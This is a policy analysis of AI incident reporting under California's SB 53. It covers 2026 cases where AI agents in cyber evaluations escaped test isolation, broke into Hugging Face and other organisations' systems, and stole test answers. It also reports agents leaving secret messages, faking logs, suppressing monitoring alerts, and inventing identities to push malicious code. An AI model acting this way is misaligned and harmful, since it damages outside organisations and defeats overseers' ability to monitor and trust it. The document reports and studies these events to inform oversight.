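The economic models also fit the order only loosely. Customers never saw the reports, so the mechanism that Matthews and Postlewaite describe could have worked only through the government, which wasn't deciding whether to approve models. A developer might still have avoided a test because a bad result could lead to awkward questions or stricter rules later, while having no result probably wouldn't.

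Developers also test because they need to know what their models can do in order to fix and sell them, a motive the simplest version of the theory leaves out. By October 2024, METR had worked with OpenAI and Anthropic to test GPT-4, Claude 2, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview before release. GPT-4 and Claude 2 came out before the order existed, so the companies allowed those tests without a reporting duty. Even so, a company can be keen to test for some abilities and reluctant to test for others.

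Liability could make it less profitable for sellers to skip testing. In the earlier example, suppose a seller had to pay 30 to injured bystanders whenever an untested product turned out to be faulty. A seller who didn't test would earn 50 − 0.5 × 30 = 35 on average, and one who tested would earn 40. But if courts punished only sellers who had known about the fault, liability would give sellers another reason not to test. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* argued that companies' incentives would have to change through required safety measures or clearer liability. The example supports that view only if the law also holds a company responsible for what it chose not to find out.

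A company that deals with the same agency every quarter also has to think about its reputation. If it keeps telling officials that it has run no tests, they may start to push for rules that require testing. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight* predicts that American developers will join the 2026 scheme for a similar reason, "if only to forestall more invasive regulation later". This pressure works only if companies believe the threat of regulation, and they may not under a government that has just repealed a reporting duty.

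The most direct solution is for the regulator to require a particular test. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to evaluate them. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019) found that sellers who choose their own tests are likely to favour simple pass/fail ones, and that a planner could improve matters by raising the standard for a pass. METR gave the bureau a list of tests it could ask about, including Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges. Asking for a Cybench score would have come close to requiring the test, although the proposal didn't specify what would happen if a company had no score.

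If a rule names a test, developers know what to prepare for. SIIA told the bureau that the benchmarks in its survey "have some risk of gaming" and would need to change over time. A developer could, for example, train a model specifically to do well on them. Someone would also need to check how much effort the developer had put into a required test, as with a registered evaluation.

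## California's frontier AI law and the incidents it leaves out

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, eight months after President Trump rescinded the federal reporting duty. The law took effect in January 2026 and requires developers of the most powerful models to publish their safety plans and report certain incidents to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (OES). In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into another company's servers during a test, and an OES official told legislators that the incident fell below the law's reporting threshold.

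### Who has to report

SB 53 uses the same computing threshold as the 2023 federal order. Under the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or started to. A frontier developer is "large", and has more duties, if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

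The public can't easily tell which companies these are, because the law doesn't make them publish how much computing power they used. In late January 2026, the only publicly known frontier developers were OpenAI and xAI, and only OpenAI was a large one, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* (2026). Others may have crossed the threshold without announcing it. By January 2027, and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend any updates to these definitions, taking into account whether outsiders could verify which companies they cover.

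Models below SB 53's threshold can cause incidents too. At a joint hearing of two Assembly committees on AI and cybersecurity on 10 August 2026, Kyla Guru, who works on cyber threats at Anthropic, said that one of the models in her company's test incidents was not a frontier model (transcript in CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2026). She asked whether the threshold should come down. SB 53 encourages developers to report incidents with smaller models but doesn't require it.

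### Safety plans and risk summaries

Most of the law concerns catastrophic risk. This means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do this in one of three ways:

- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
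- by carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- by evading the control of its developer or user.

| Duty | Who | When | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large frontier developers | Reviewed yearly; material changes published within 30 days | The public, with redactions |
| Transparency report | All frontier developers | By the release of a new or substantially modified model | The public, with redactions |
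| Summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Large frontier developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses | OES |
| Report of a critical safety incident | All frontier developers | Within 15 days of discovery | OES |
| Warning of imminent danger from such an incident | All frontier developers | Within 24 hours | Police or another suitable authority |

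In its framework, a large developer explains how it decides that a model has become dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside assessors and how it responds to incidents. The transparency report is less detailed, and a smaller frontier developer need only give basic facts such as the release date, languages and intended uses. A large one must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the part outside evaluators played. It can do this in the system card that developers already publish with a model.

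A developer doesn't have to publish a transparency report for a model it uses only internally. The summaries that developers send to OES partly fill this gap, but they cover "any assessment", so a developer that made no assessment would have nothing to summarise. The 2023 federal order had the same weakness.

Unlike the order, SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its own published framework, and the state can seek a fine if it doesn't. If the developer promises in its framework to run a test before release, it has to run it. But the law sets no minimum for these promises, and companies have a reason to promise little or to word their promises loosely, since a vague commitment is harder to break. A California Assembly committee analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), called the law a "very light-touch approach" that prescribes no particular standards for these disclosures.

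The frameworks are weak evidence that the law changed what companies do, because the major developers had already been publishing such frameworks voluntarily, as the legislature noted in the bill.

### Deadlines, secrecy and fines

Under section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code, which Counsel Stack reproduces, an incident report covers the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model. The report doesn't have to include how many times the developer ran the model or how often similar behaviour had occurred.

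The 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident, not when it happens. A company with poor monitoring may discover an incident late or never.

The 24-hour duty provides limited early warning because it applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents, most of which require somebody to have been hurt. If a model escaped its developer's control and got into a hospital's network, where it could shut down equipment, the escape would probably not be a critical safety incident until a patient was injured. The 24-hour clock would start earlier only if the model had also deceived its developer in the way the law describes.

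Members of the public can file reports through the same portal as developers, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. OES is required to review only the developers' reports.

Incident reports and internal-risk summaries are exempt from California's public records law. OES and the Attorney General may pass incident reports to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies or the federal government. Starting in 2027, OES must give the legislature and the governor an anonymized, aggregated summary of the incidents each year. The law covers so few companies that even a vague description could identify one of them, so OES may have to leave out most of the useful detail. If OES received no qualifying reports in 2026, its first summary will list no incidents, even though OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed that year that their models had broken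 into outside systems.

SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the Attorney General can sue for them. For a company just over the revenue threshold, one fine is at most 0.2% of annual revenue. An earlier version of the bill allowed $10 million. The fines apply only to large frontier developers. Smaller ones must also report incidents, but the law sets no fine if they don't.

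### Four kinds of critical safety incident

| What happened | Harm needed before a report is due |
|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or theft | Death or bodily injury |
| A catastrophic risk came about | Probably more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage |
| Loss of control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury |
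| A frontier model deceived its developer to get around controls or monitoring | None, but the behaviour must show materially increased catastrophic risk |

SB 53 requires developers to report the theft or alteration of a model's weights only if somebody is hurt as a result. If a foreign government stole the weights of OpenAI's best model, OpenAI would not have to report the theft until it led to an injury, and by then the government might have been using the model for months. The law's whistleblower chapter uses a slightly wider definition that includes thefts that only damage property, but that definition doesn't govern what developers report.

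The law refers to "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk" without repeating the figures that define such a risk. Presumably the risk materializes only when the harm reaches that scale. Property damage above $1 billion is enough, even if nobody is killed or injured, but a fall in a company's share price doesn't count. OES would learn of a disaster this large even without a report, though it might not know that an AI model was involved.

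Under California's law, losing control of a model is a reportable incident if it injures even one person, but the law doesn't define loss of control. A developer would not have to report a model that escaped and emptied a thousand bank accounts if nobody was physically hurt and the losses stayed below $1 billion.

Deception is the only kind of incident that a developer must report before anyone has been harmed. The model must have used deceptive techniques against its own developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, so a chatbot that lies to a customer doesn't count. The behaviour must also demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk", which excludes deception about something trivial, but the law doesn't define how much of an increase is material.

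The bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, had described a broader reporting requirement. A California Senate press release from his office listed weapons threats, "major cyber-attacks" and "loss of model control" as examples of what companies would report, and didn't mention injury. In September 2025, legislators narrowed the bill to answer its opponents, partly by limiting some kinds of incident to those that cause harm. Another change broadened the bill by lowering the threshold for catastrophic risk. An earlier California Assembly analysis describes a version that set it at 100 deaths, twice the final figure.

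### The exemption for tests of deception

Developers run tests to find out whether a model will deceive them. A tester might give the model a task, let it discover that a monitor will block the easiest solution, and watch whether it disables the monitor and hides what it did. SB 53 requires developers to report deception only when it occurs "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", so deception in these tests is exempt.

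The exemption probably exists because developers would otherwise have an incentive not to test for deception. As an invented example, suppose a developer runs 10,000 trials of this kind and the model deceives it in 100 of them. Without the exemption, the developer might have to file 100 incident reports, while a competitor that ran no trials would file none and look safer. The law firm Fenwick made a similar complaint about California's disengagement count. The exemption also spares OES from having to separate deliberately provoked failures from unexpected ones.

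The drawback is that OES may not learn what the tests found. If one model deceived its testers in 5% of trials and its successor did so in 60%, officials would want to know, but the developer would not have to file an incident report. Some of this might appear in the successor's transparency report or in a summary of internal risk, but the developer writes these documents itself, and the law doesn't require it to include failure rates. OES could get the information without discouraging tests if developers had to report, confidentially and at regular intervals, how many trials they ran and how many ended in deception, because running more trials would not by itself raise the failure rate.

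Developers may also read the exemption too broadly. The words "this behavior" refer to deceiving the developer, so on a plain reading the exemption covers only tests designed to provoke deception. If a model unexpectedly falsifies its logs during a test of its coding ability, the exemption shouldn't apply. But the developer is the first to decide whether it applies, and could describe a broad red-teaming exercise as designed to elicit every kind of misbehaviour. The San Francisco news site Mission Local summarised the reporting duty as covering incidents "that happen outside of an evaluation", which implies a much wider exemption than the text contains. If companies read it that way too, they would report few test failures to OES.

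### Did the Hugging Face breach qualify?

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test of their hacking ability and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and data, apparently to find the answers to the test. OpenAI announced the breach on 21 July. If it was a critical safety incident, OpenAI had to report it to OES by 5 August at the latest.

Five days after that date, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, asked OES at the hearing whether it had received any reports through its portal. Jonathan Snow, deputy director of OES's homeland security division, replied that OES was working with OpenAI and Anthropic to share information. He then said, referring to Bauer-Kahan's earlier remarks, that OpenAI "did not meet the threshold". He had already told the committees that the recent incidents came to light through voluntary disclosure.

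Snow gave no further reasons. Bauer-Kahan listed what she believed were the reporting requirements, including a spending threshold and either 50 people killed or injured or $1 billion in damage. Her list was stricter than the law, which sets no spending or revenue threshold for reporting incidents and requires only a single injury in cases of stolen weights or loss of control. Neither of them discussed deception. The hearing's background paper, the California Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), also left it out. It described reportable incidents as those that cause death, injury or more than $1 billion in damage.

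Snow was almost certainly right about the kinds of incident that require harm. The breach was a cyberattack without human direction, one of the three ways a catastrophe can occur under the law, but there were no reports of injuries or of damage close to $1 billion.

Deception is a closer call, and the answer depends on four points:

- *Was it a frontier model?* Probably, though OpenAI would have to confirm how much computing went into the models involved, one of which was an unreleased prototype.
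- *Did it deceive OpenAI to get around controls or monitoring?* METR, which OpenAI allowed to investigate, found that agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs, according to Mission Local. Faking logs is deceptive. It would count if the agents were trying to mislead OpenAI's monitoring, and might not if they only wanted a better test score.
- *Was the test designed to elicit deception?* It was designed to measure hacking ability, so the exemption probably doesn't apply. OpenAI could answer that it had deliberately weakened the models' safeguards to see what they would do.
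- *Did the behaviour show materially increased catastrophic risk?* This is the hardest point. The agents got into a well-defended company without human help, which suggests that they could attack a more dangerous target. But it is a long way from Hugging Face to 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

A cautious company could reasonably have filed a report, but not filing one was also defensible. Snow also spoke roughly two weeks before METR published its findings, so he may not have known about the faked logs. John Lindsay, who represented OpenAI at the hearing, said that "loss of control" had both technical and legal meanings and that he couldn't classify the incident until the company finished its investigation.

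An OES spokesperson later defended the narrow trigger, telling Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is sensible, because most such incidents are ordinary break-ins unrelated to how a model behaves. But a rule could exclude those and still cover a company's own models attacking someone else's servers.

Bauer-Kahan said it was no secret that no company had met the law's thresholds when it passed, and that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". Mission Local took her to mean the thresholds for incidents. In the transcript, she seems to mean the thresholds that decide which companies the law covers, because she then calls the incident definition a "secondary problem". According to the Institute for Law & AI, at least OpenAI had met the coverage thresholds by January 2026. Nobody outside the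 government can check whether a company has filed its incident reports or internal-risk summaries, because both are confidential.

She also thought the state had probably learned more from the companies' voluntary accounts than it would have from reports required under SB 53. The accounts were certainly longer than the form requires. But a company that volunteers information decides how much to give. OpenAI, for example, restricted METR's investigation to an 18-day period.

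### Would the vetoed bill have covered it?

Wiener had first tried to pass a stronger law, SB 1047. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that it singled out large, expensive models regardless of whether they were used in risky settings. After the Hugging Face breach, Wiener told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered it, "given the multiple state pathways to trigger the bill".

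The California Assembly analysis of SB 53 includes a summary of the earlier bill, SB 1047, that partly supports him. SB 1047 would have covered models that exceeded the same computing threshold and cost more than $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have needed cybersecurity safeguards, a way to shut the model down completely and reasonable measures against critical harm. An unreleased prototype could therefore have fallen under the bill if it had cost enough. Penalties would have applied if a model caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or created an imminent risk to public safety. A break-in with stolen credentials might well have met one of those conditions, even with fewer than 50 victims.

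The penalties were also larger, at up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model for a first offence and 30% for later ones. If that computing cost $100 million, the maximum penalty would be $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53.

But a bill that exposed OpenAI to penalties would not necessarily have required it to report the breach. That depends on how SB 1047 defined a reportable incident, which the committee's summary leaves out. The summary also doesn't show that the bill would have prevented the breach. OpenAI already had an isolated test environment, and its models found a flaw in it.

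### The state sues OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the breach. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) describes claims of public nuisance and of unfair or fraudulent business practices. Neither claim depends on whether the breach was reportable under SB 53. The older laws behind these claims also let the state seek more than a fine. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

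Much of the dispute is about what OpenAI has disclosed. The state accuses OpenAI of stonewalling its investigations (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*). Attorney General Rob Bonta's office says that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing but hasn't answered detailed questions about those incidents (The Vanguard USA, 2026, *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*). According to the complaint, OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public material, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. No court has tested these allegations. OpenAI replied that it had published detailed technical and independent reports, that it was cooperating with the Attorney General, and that the suit singled it out for a problem every major lab has found.

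If the figure of 80 is right, it gives some idea of how much SB 53's definition excludes. A law that covered all 80 would have given the state a dated list without a subpoena, and reporting none of them could have cost OpenAI up to $80 million. Investigators would still have needed other powers to get answers to the detailed questions, because the reporting form is short.

Bonta also pointed to OpenAI's October disclosure that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. This seems closer to SB 53's deception clause than the Hugging Face breach does, because the agents were doing work inside the company, not being tested. If they acted deceptively, the main question would be whether their behavior demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI may have reported this to OES, but the public has no way to find out.

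### Proposals to widen the duty

OpenAI asked for a stronger law before Bonta sued. On 21 August, it became the first major AI company to call for changes to SB 53, which it had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*). It wanted the law to cover frontier models still in training or evaluation and to require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents, meaning behaviour that "could bypass" another organisation's defences and expose its private data.

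Under this definition, the Hugging Face breach would almost certainly have been a serious incident. Because the definition says "could", an event would qualify even if nobody had been injured yet. A duty to monitor would also address a weakness in the current law, which requires developers to report what they discover but not to monitor their tests.

The definition is still narrow in ways that suit developers. It leaves out anything that happens within the developer's own systems, such as agents disabling its monitors. It also requires both a breach of security and a threat to confidential information, so a model that took over someone else's server just to use its computing power might not count. SB 53's incident rules don't exclude unreleased models, since the reporting form asks about internal use. The requirement for harm, more than the models' stage of development, kept the breach from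 being clearly reportable.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi et al., 2026), a November report for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, advised California to ensure that "sufficient information on serious incidents" reaches the government. It also listed how officials sort through incident information among the early choices that will shape how the state manages AI risk for years. It defended SB 53 as a first step that lets companies design their own safety practices while public bodies verify the claims. Singer and colleagues aren't detached observers, since Singer helped write the 2025 report on which SB 53 is based, and by publication other contributors had moved to OES, Anthropic and OpenAI.

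Eight days later, Newsom released recommendations from four experts he had appointed in the autumn. They want developers to report more kinds of safety incident, and to report critical ones within 48 hours instead of 15 days, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). They also want the state to set baseline standards, require independent testing during training as well as after release, and have the power to order an emergency shutdown, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). These are proposals for legislation, and legislators could not introduce new bills until 7 December. Newsom had signed two bills on AI auditors in September, but SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident appeared unchanged as of late November.

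Widening the definition of a reportable incident would matter more than shortening the deadline. Even with a 48-hour deadline, OpenAI could have argued that it had nothing to report in July under the present definition. A wider definition would have given OES a report by 5 August without any change to the deadline. A 48-hour deadline would help if an attack was still under way. A developer could send a rough account in that time and correct it later, since SB 53 already allows amended reports.

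## The AI test incidents disclosed in 2026

The Hugging Face breach was one of several cases in 2026 in which AI models reached other organisations' computers during testing or training. California officials said SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report it, and Mission Local found that the law did not cover the later cases at Anthropic and Meta either. Most of what the public knows about these incidents comes from companies that chose to publish, so the cases show how much developers disclose when the law does not require it.

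### When each company knew

OpenAI's models escaped ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. The test was meant to run without internet access. Anthropic's models were attempting hacking exercises built by an outside partner, Irregular. According to the instructions, there was no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's technical report of 26 August and Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

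| | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Anthropic's first three incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Models broke into outside systems | 11–13 July | From April |
| Staff first noticed related behaviour | Late May | 23 July |
| Company realised what its models had done | 20 July | 23–24 July |
| Company told those affected | 20 July | 27 July, though it was still trying to reach one organisation on 30 July |
| Public learned of the breach | 16 July from Hugging Face, which didn't know whose model it was; 21 July from OpenAI | 30 July, from Anthropic |
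| SB 53 report required | No, according to the state's emergency office | No, according to Mission Local |

Most of the delay came before the companies understood what had happened, and both acted quickly after that. Even if Anthropic's first incident took place on the last day of April, the company took 84 days to notice it and only seven more to tell the public. SB 53's 15-day deadline starts at discovery, so it would not have made Anthropic publish any sooner.

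The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July hadn't noticed the intrusions. Those incidents might never have become known if Anthropic hadn't searched its own logs.

OpenAI had several earlier chances to act. Around 26 May, when its agents (models working on tasks with software tools) first got onto the internet, an internal team noticed some of the activity. On 27 June an alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, but they advised that it could continue. On 5 July staff found that agents had taken control of an internal software server. Staff rebuilt the server and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July. Shortly after midnight UTC that night, agents were on the internet again. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that the company missed or failed to act on, and OpenAI concedes that some could have led to an earlier response.

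If a law had required developers to report within 15 days whenever a model escaped its test environment, OpenAI's report would have been due around 10 June, a month before the breach. Writing it might have made senior staff ask whether the tests should continue. But OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't understand the significance of the agents' communications in early July, so the company might have missed the deadline.

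### Incidents that came out another way

According to Mission Local, Reuters reported in September that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German website in May. The public learned of the incident from a news agency about four months after it happened.

*Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) describes a case involving the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government agency that publishes health statistics. It was one of three public data providers that AI agents probed for weaknesses between 25 May and 21 June, after failing to get data in the ordinary way. No attempt to exploit a weakness succeeded. Transluce, an independent laboratory, found the probes in the records of a public website-scanning service, so it didn't need developers to disclose them. It linked two of the three cases to OpenAI's agents.

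Meta also disclosed that its systems had gained unauthorized access to other organisations, according to Mission Local. Lemieux and Abouzeid's collection of 18 incidents doesn't include a Meta case, although they looked for incidents made public between February and September. They required an accessible primary source, such as a company's own report, and excluded cases known only from the press. Google's Gemini appears in their collection only in a simulated scenario. This is poor evidence that Google had no real incidents, because the collection would also lack real incidents from a company that hadn't searched its logs or hadn't published what it found.

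Anthropic is the clearest example of a company that searched for incidents because another company disclosed one. It began reviewing 141,006 evaluation runs two days after OpenAI's announcement, and says it did so in response. It then urged other developers to review theirs. This is good evidence that publishing an incident can make a competitor search harder for its own. However, OpenAI's announcement was voluntary, and a confidential report to a state agency would not have reached Anthropic.

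### Later corrections

OpenAI (2026) first announced the breach on 21 July, describing models so focused on a test that they stole its answers. It didn't mention then the signs in May and June or the restart of testing on 7 July. A week after the announcement, it added that the models had also used four accounts on four other services, and a few more in other evaluations. It described the agents' earlier activity at a security conference on 5 August and published a detailed timeline on 26 August. It has since said that it is notifying "dozens of third parties", according to Lemieux and Abouzeid, and that checking its logs will take months.

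Anthropic's explanation also changed. In July, it called its incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment (the models' tendency to behave as intended), partly because the models' written reasoning had treated the real systems as part of a simulation. By September, Anthropic had concluded that this reasoning was biased towards seeing the systems as simulated, and had found a fourth incident.

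A company that publishes early will inevitably have to make some corrections. Both first accounts were also more favorable to the company than the later ones, which is a reason for a reporting law to require updates. A regulator that received only OpenAI's announcement of 21 July would have known about the breach but not about the decision to resume testing two weeks before.

### What the outside investigators could examine

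OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, examine the breach. They agreed on the terms on 29 July. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains that OpenAI set the investigation period as 26 June to 13 July. Those 18 days are about a third of the eight weeks between the agents' first access to the internet and OpenAI's response on 20 July.

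In practice the investigators saw even less of that period, because nearly all the transcripts they read dated from 7 July or later. This may be why Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the scope as 7–13 July. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a summary by Redwood researcher Greenblatt, gives the same dates.

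The two sides agreed on seven questions, mostly about which models took part, what instructions they had and how they behaved. They left out:

- whether the behaviour belonged to a wider pattern, and whether agents would have done worse things in other circumstances
- how it had developed in training
- how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, and how far the security compromise went
- how well OpenAI had investigated and whether its planned fixes would work.

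The questions the investigation covered may have mattered more than the dates it covered. The 18 days included both the alert of 27 June and the restart of 7 July, but the investigators had agreed not to assess how OpenAI handled them, so the public has only OpenAI's account of why it kept testing.

OpenAI relaxed other limits as the work went on. It had planned to give the investigators two days on its premises but allowed six. At first they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. That selection favored agents that joined the attack, so it couldn't show what share of all agents did. On the last visit OpenAI added 1,196 transcripts, found by searching for agents that had used an unauthorized message board. The investigators could then estimate that about 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 joined the attack.

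They still couldn't run the model responsible for about 95% of the activity, because OpenAI had blocked access to it, even for its own researchers. There was also too much text to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model in the attack, to analyse it. They warned that Sol tended to accept the agents' own view of what they were doing, and that they might not have noticed if it had lied.

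OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, apart from the general terms of the work. The investigators said they had noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. They also admitted in a footnote that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future had affected their judgement when drafting and editing, though they stood by their findings. The worry is reasonable, but it may make even a careful investigation gentler when the company can refuse the next one.

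METR wants outsiders to be able to run the models involved and examine their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. In this case, outsiders could do neither for the main model.

### Which tests stopped

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. When it disclosed the incidents a week later, it gave no date for restarting the evaluations. It said it would monitor evaluation transcripts continuously and check its outside partners more rigorously. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the organisation's incident monitor, adds that Anthropic temporarily halted some training but does not specify which.

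OpenAI stopped its active ExploitGym runs after the alert of 19 July and blocked the evaluation altogether the next day. By 23 July it had shut down most work with the family of models behind the breach, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the main model and those derived from it. Before less risky cyber evaluations could restart, staff had to clear each type of work separately, with conditions on its network access, instructions, monitoring and review.

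The case for stopping the evaluations is strong. OpenAI had already paused briefly, made a repair and restarted, and its agents escaped again within a day. On 19 July, after the Hugging Face attack had ended, agents in further evaluations took control of parts of OpenAI's own research systems. More testing in the same environment would have put more outsiders at risk. Anthropic didn't know at first how many of its environments had the same fault, so it was also sensible to stop all its cyber evaluations while it checked.

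The pauses may also have left dangerous abilities untested for a time. Developers use cyber evaluations to determine which safeguards a model needs, so continuing to train or release models without these evaluations would be risky. The evidence for such a gap in testing is weaker. OpenAI prevented further tests of its most troublesome model by locking it away, but the company had also stopped using that model, so it had less need of the results.

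While Anthropic's own cyber evaluations were stopped, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran cyber evaluations on models from Anthropic and OpenAI between 25 and 28 July. By September, Anthropic had recreated its incidents to see how other models would behave. Newer models acted harmfully in about 30% of those runs, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5, the model in one of the original incidents. OpenAI built a test of how often a model attacks the surrounding infrastructure during ExploitGym.

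These are better safety tests than either company had before the summer, at least for this kind of behaviour. To find out whether the pauses left a harmful gap, an outsider would need to know when each evaluation stopped and restarted, and which models each company trained or released in between.

The repairs could also change what future test results mean. OpenAI found that its model could become more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when it ran with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. If a developer added those protections to make its tests safer, its results would improve even if the underlying model were just as dangerous. Better isolation avoids this problem because it limits the damage a model can do without making the test easier. OpenAI says it is strengthening isolation and monitoring.

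### What 122 runs can show

The UK institute's tests also produced incidents, which it described in an August report. It had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards. In the most serious case, an agent invented identities to try to persuade a real software maintainer to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused.

According to Lemieux and Abouzeid, the institute counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of its 122 runs. They also give the number of actions and runs for two models. The rest of this table follows from these figures if each run used only one model.

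| Model | Runs | Unsanctioned actions | Actions per 100 runs | Runs with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 17 | 40 | 8 or 9 (19–21%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 2 | 6 | 1 or 2 (3–6%) |
| All other runs | 44 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 19 | 16 | 10 (8%) |

GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions must have happened in one or two of the ten affected runs, so the other eight or nine involved Mythos 5.

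A list of 19 incidents would show that Mythos 5 was responsible for most of them, but without these rates, readers couldn't tell whether it behaved worse or simply ran more often. In this case, the two models had similar numbers of runs, so the number of runs explains little of the gap.

If the runs were independent, the true overall share of runs with an incident is probably between about 4% and 15%. The comparison between models is less certain than the count of 17 actions suggests, because one run that goes wrong can produce several actions. If the two models were equally prone to misbehave, Mythos 5 would still have at least eight of the ten affected runs about 9% of the time by chance, and at least nine about 2% of the time. The 44 runs without an incident don't prove safety, because a true rate of nearly 7% would still produce no incidents in 44 runs about one time in 20.

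Such figures can also help testers plan. At a rate of 8.2% per run, a tester who makes five runs has about a 35% chance of seeing at least one unsanctioned action, and needs about 35 runs for a 95% chance. A regulator could use these figures to judge whether a developer that reports no incidents has run enough tests to be likely to find one.

The rate applies only to the institute's conditions. Some runs had faulty instructions, though the institute thought these only partly explained the behaviour. In the most serious case, it had not told the agent to avoid using the open internet or deceiving people. The institute also warned that the public doesn't get the models in the form it tested.

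Anthropic's July report also gave the total number of runs. It found breaches in six of 141,006, or about one in 23,500. The institute's rate was nearly 2,000 times higher, but the difference doesn't show how much safer Anthropic's tests were, because Anthropic counted only break-ins at real organisations, while the institute also counted lesser actions. Anthropic's total covered every reviewed run in which Claude could have reached the internet, and its search missed at least one incident. A reporting form would have to define what counts as a failure and which runs go into the total before anyone could compare two developers.

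For the Hugging Face breach, even the approximate number of agents is uncertain. OpenAI launched "tens of thousands" of agents in the ExploitGym runs, according to METR. If that means 20,000 to 100,000, the 1,200 that used the message board would be about 1% to 6% of the total. The agents also influenced one another, so a per-agent rate is a poor guide to what one agent would do alone. An incident list would record the whole attack as one event.

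### How incidents drop out of the record

Counts of these incidents vary. According to The Decoder, METR documented 44 cases of agents defying their users, escaping tests or faking results, while Lemieux and Abouzeid coded 18. They used different definitions and sources. Neither figure measures how many incidents happened, because an incident must pass through several stages before anyone can count it.

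Someone has to keep an accurate log, which is harder with AI agents than with cars or surgical patients because an agent may interfere with the record. METR found that agents had faked the output of some commands in about 7% of the transcripts it studied. The fakes it found were small experiments and easy to spot. METR saw no agent succeed in deleting its history, but could not rule out that one had.

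*A person or a monitor has to look at the log.* Anthropic did not read its April transcripts, or at least did not recognise what they showed, until July. Lemieux and Abouzeid note that OpenAI's monitors covered only 20% of samples in the training runs behind two other cases it disclosed. In one of them, models had been writing themselves instructions to hide mistakes, and the monitor caught this six weeks later. If OpenAI chose the samples at random, a problem that occurred once had at most a 20% chance of being detected, and one that occurred in ten separate samples had up to an 89% chance. Partial monitoring is therefore much better at finding common problems than rare ones, which can still be serious.

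*Searches can miss incidents.* Anthropic's first scan missed one of the four incidents it now knows about. The later review may have missed others, so the first scan may have caught less than three-quarters of all incidents. Hugging Face's first automated search found only a quarter of the stolen passwords and keys that a more careful search later recovered.

Staff have to treat the behaviour as serious. At OpenAI, people saw it in May and again in June but did not treat it as serious, and the tests continued.

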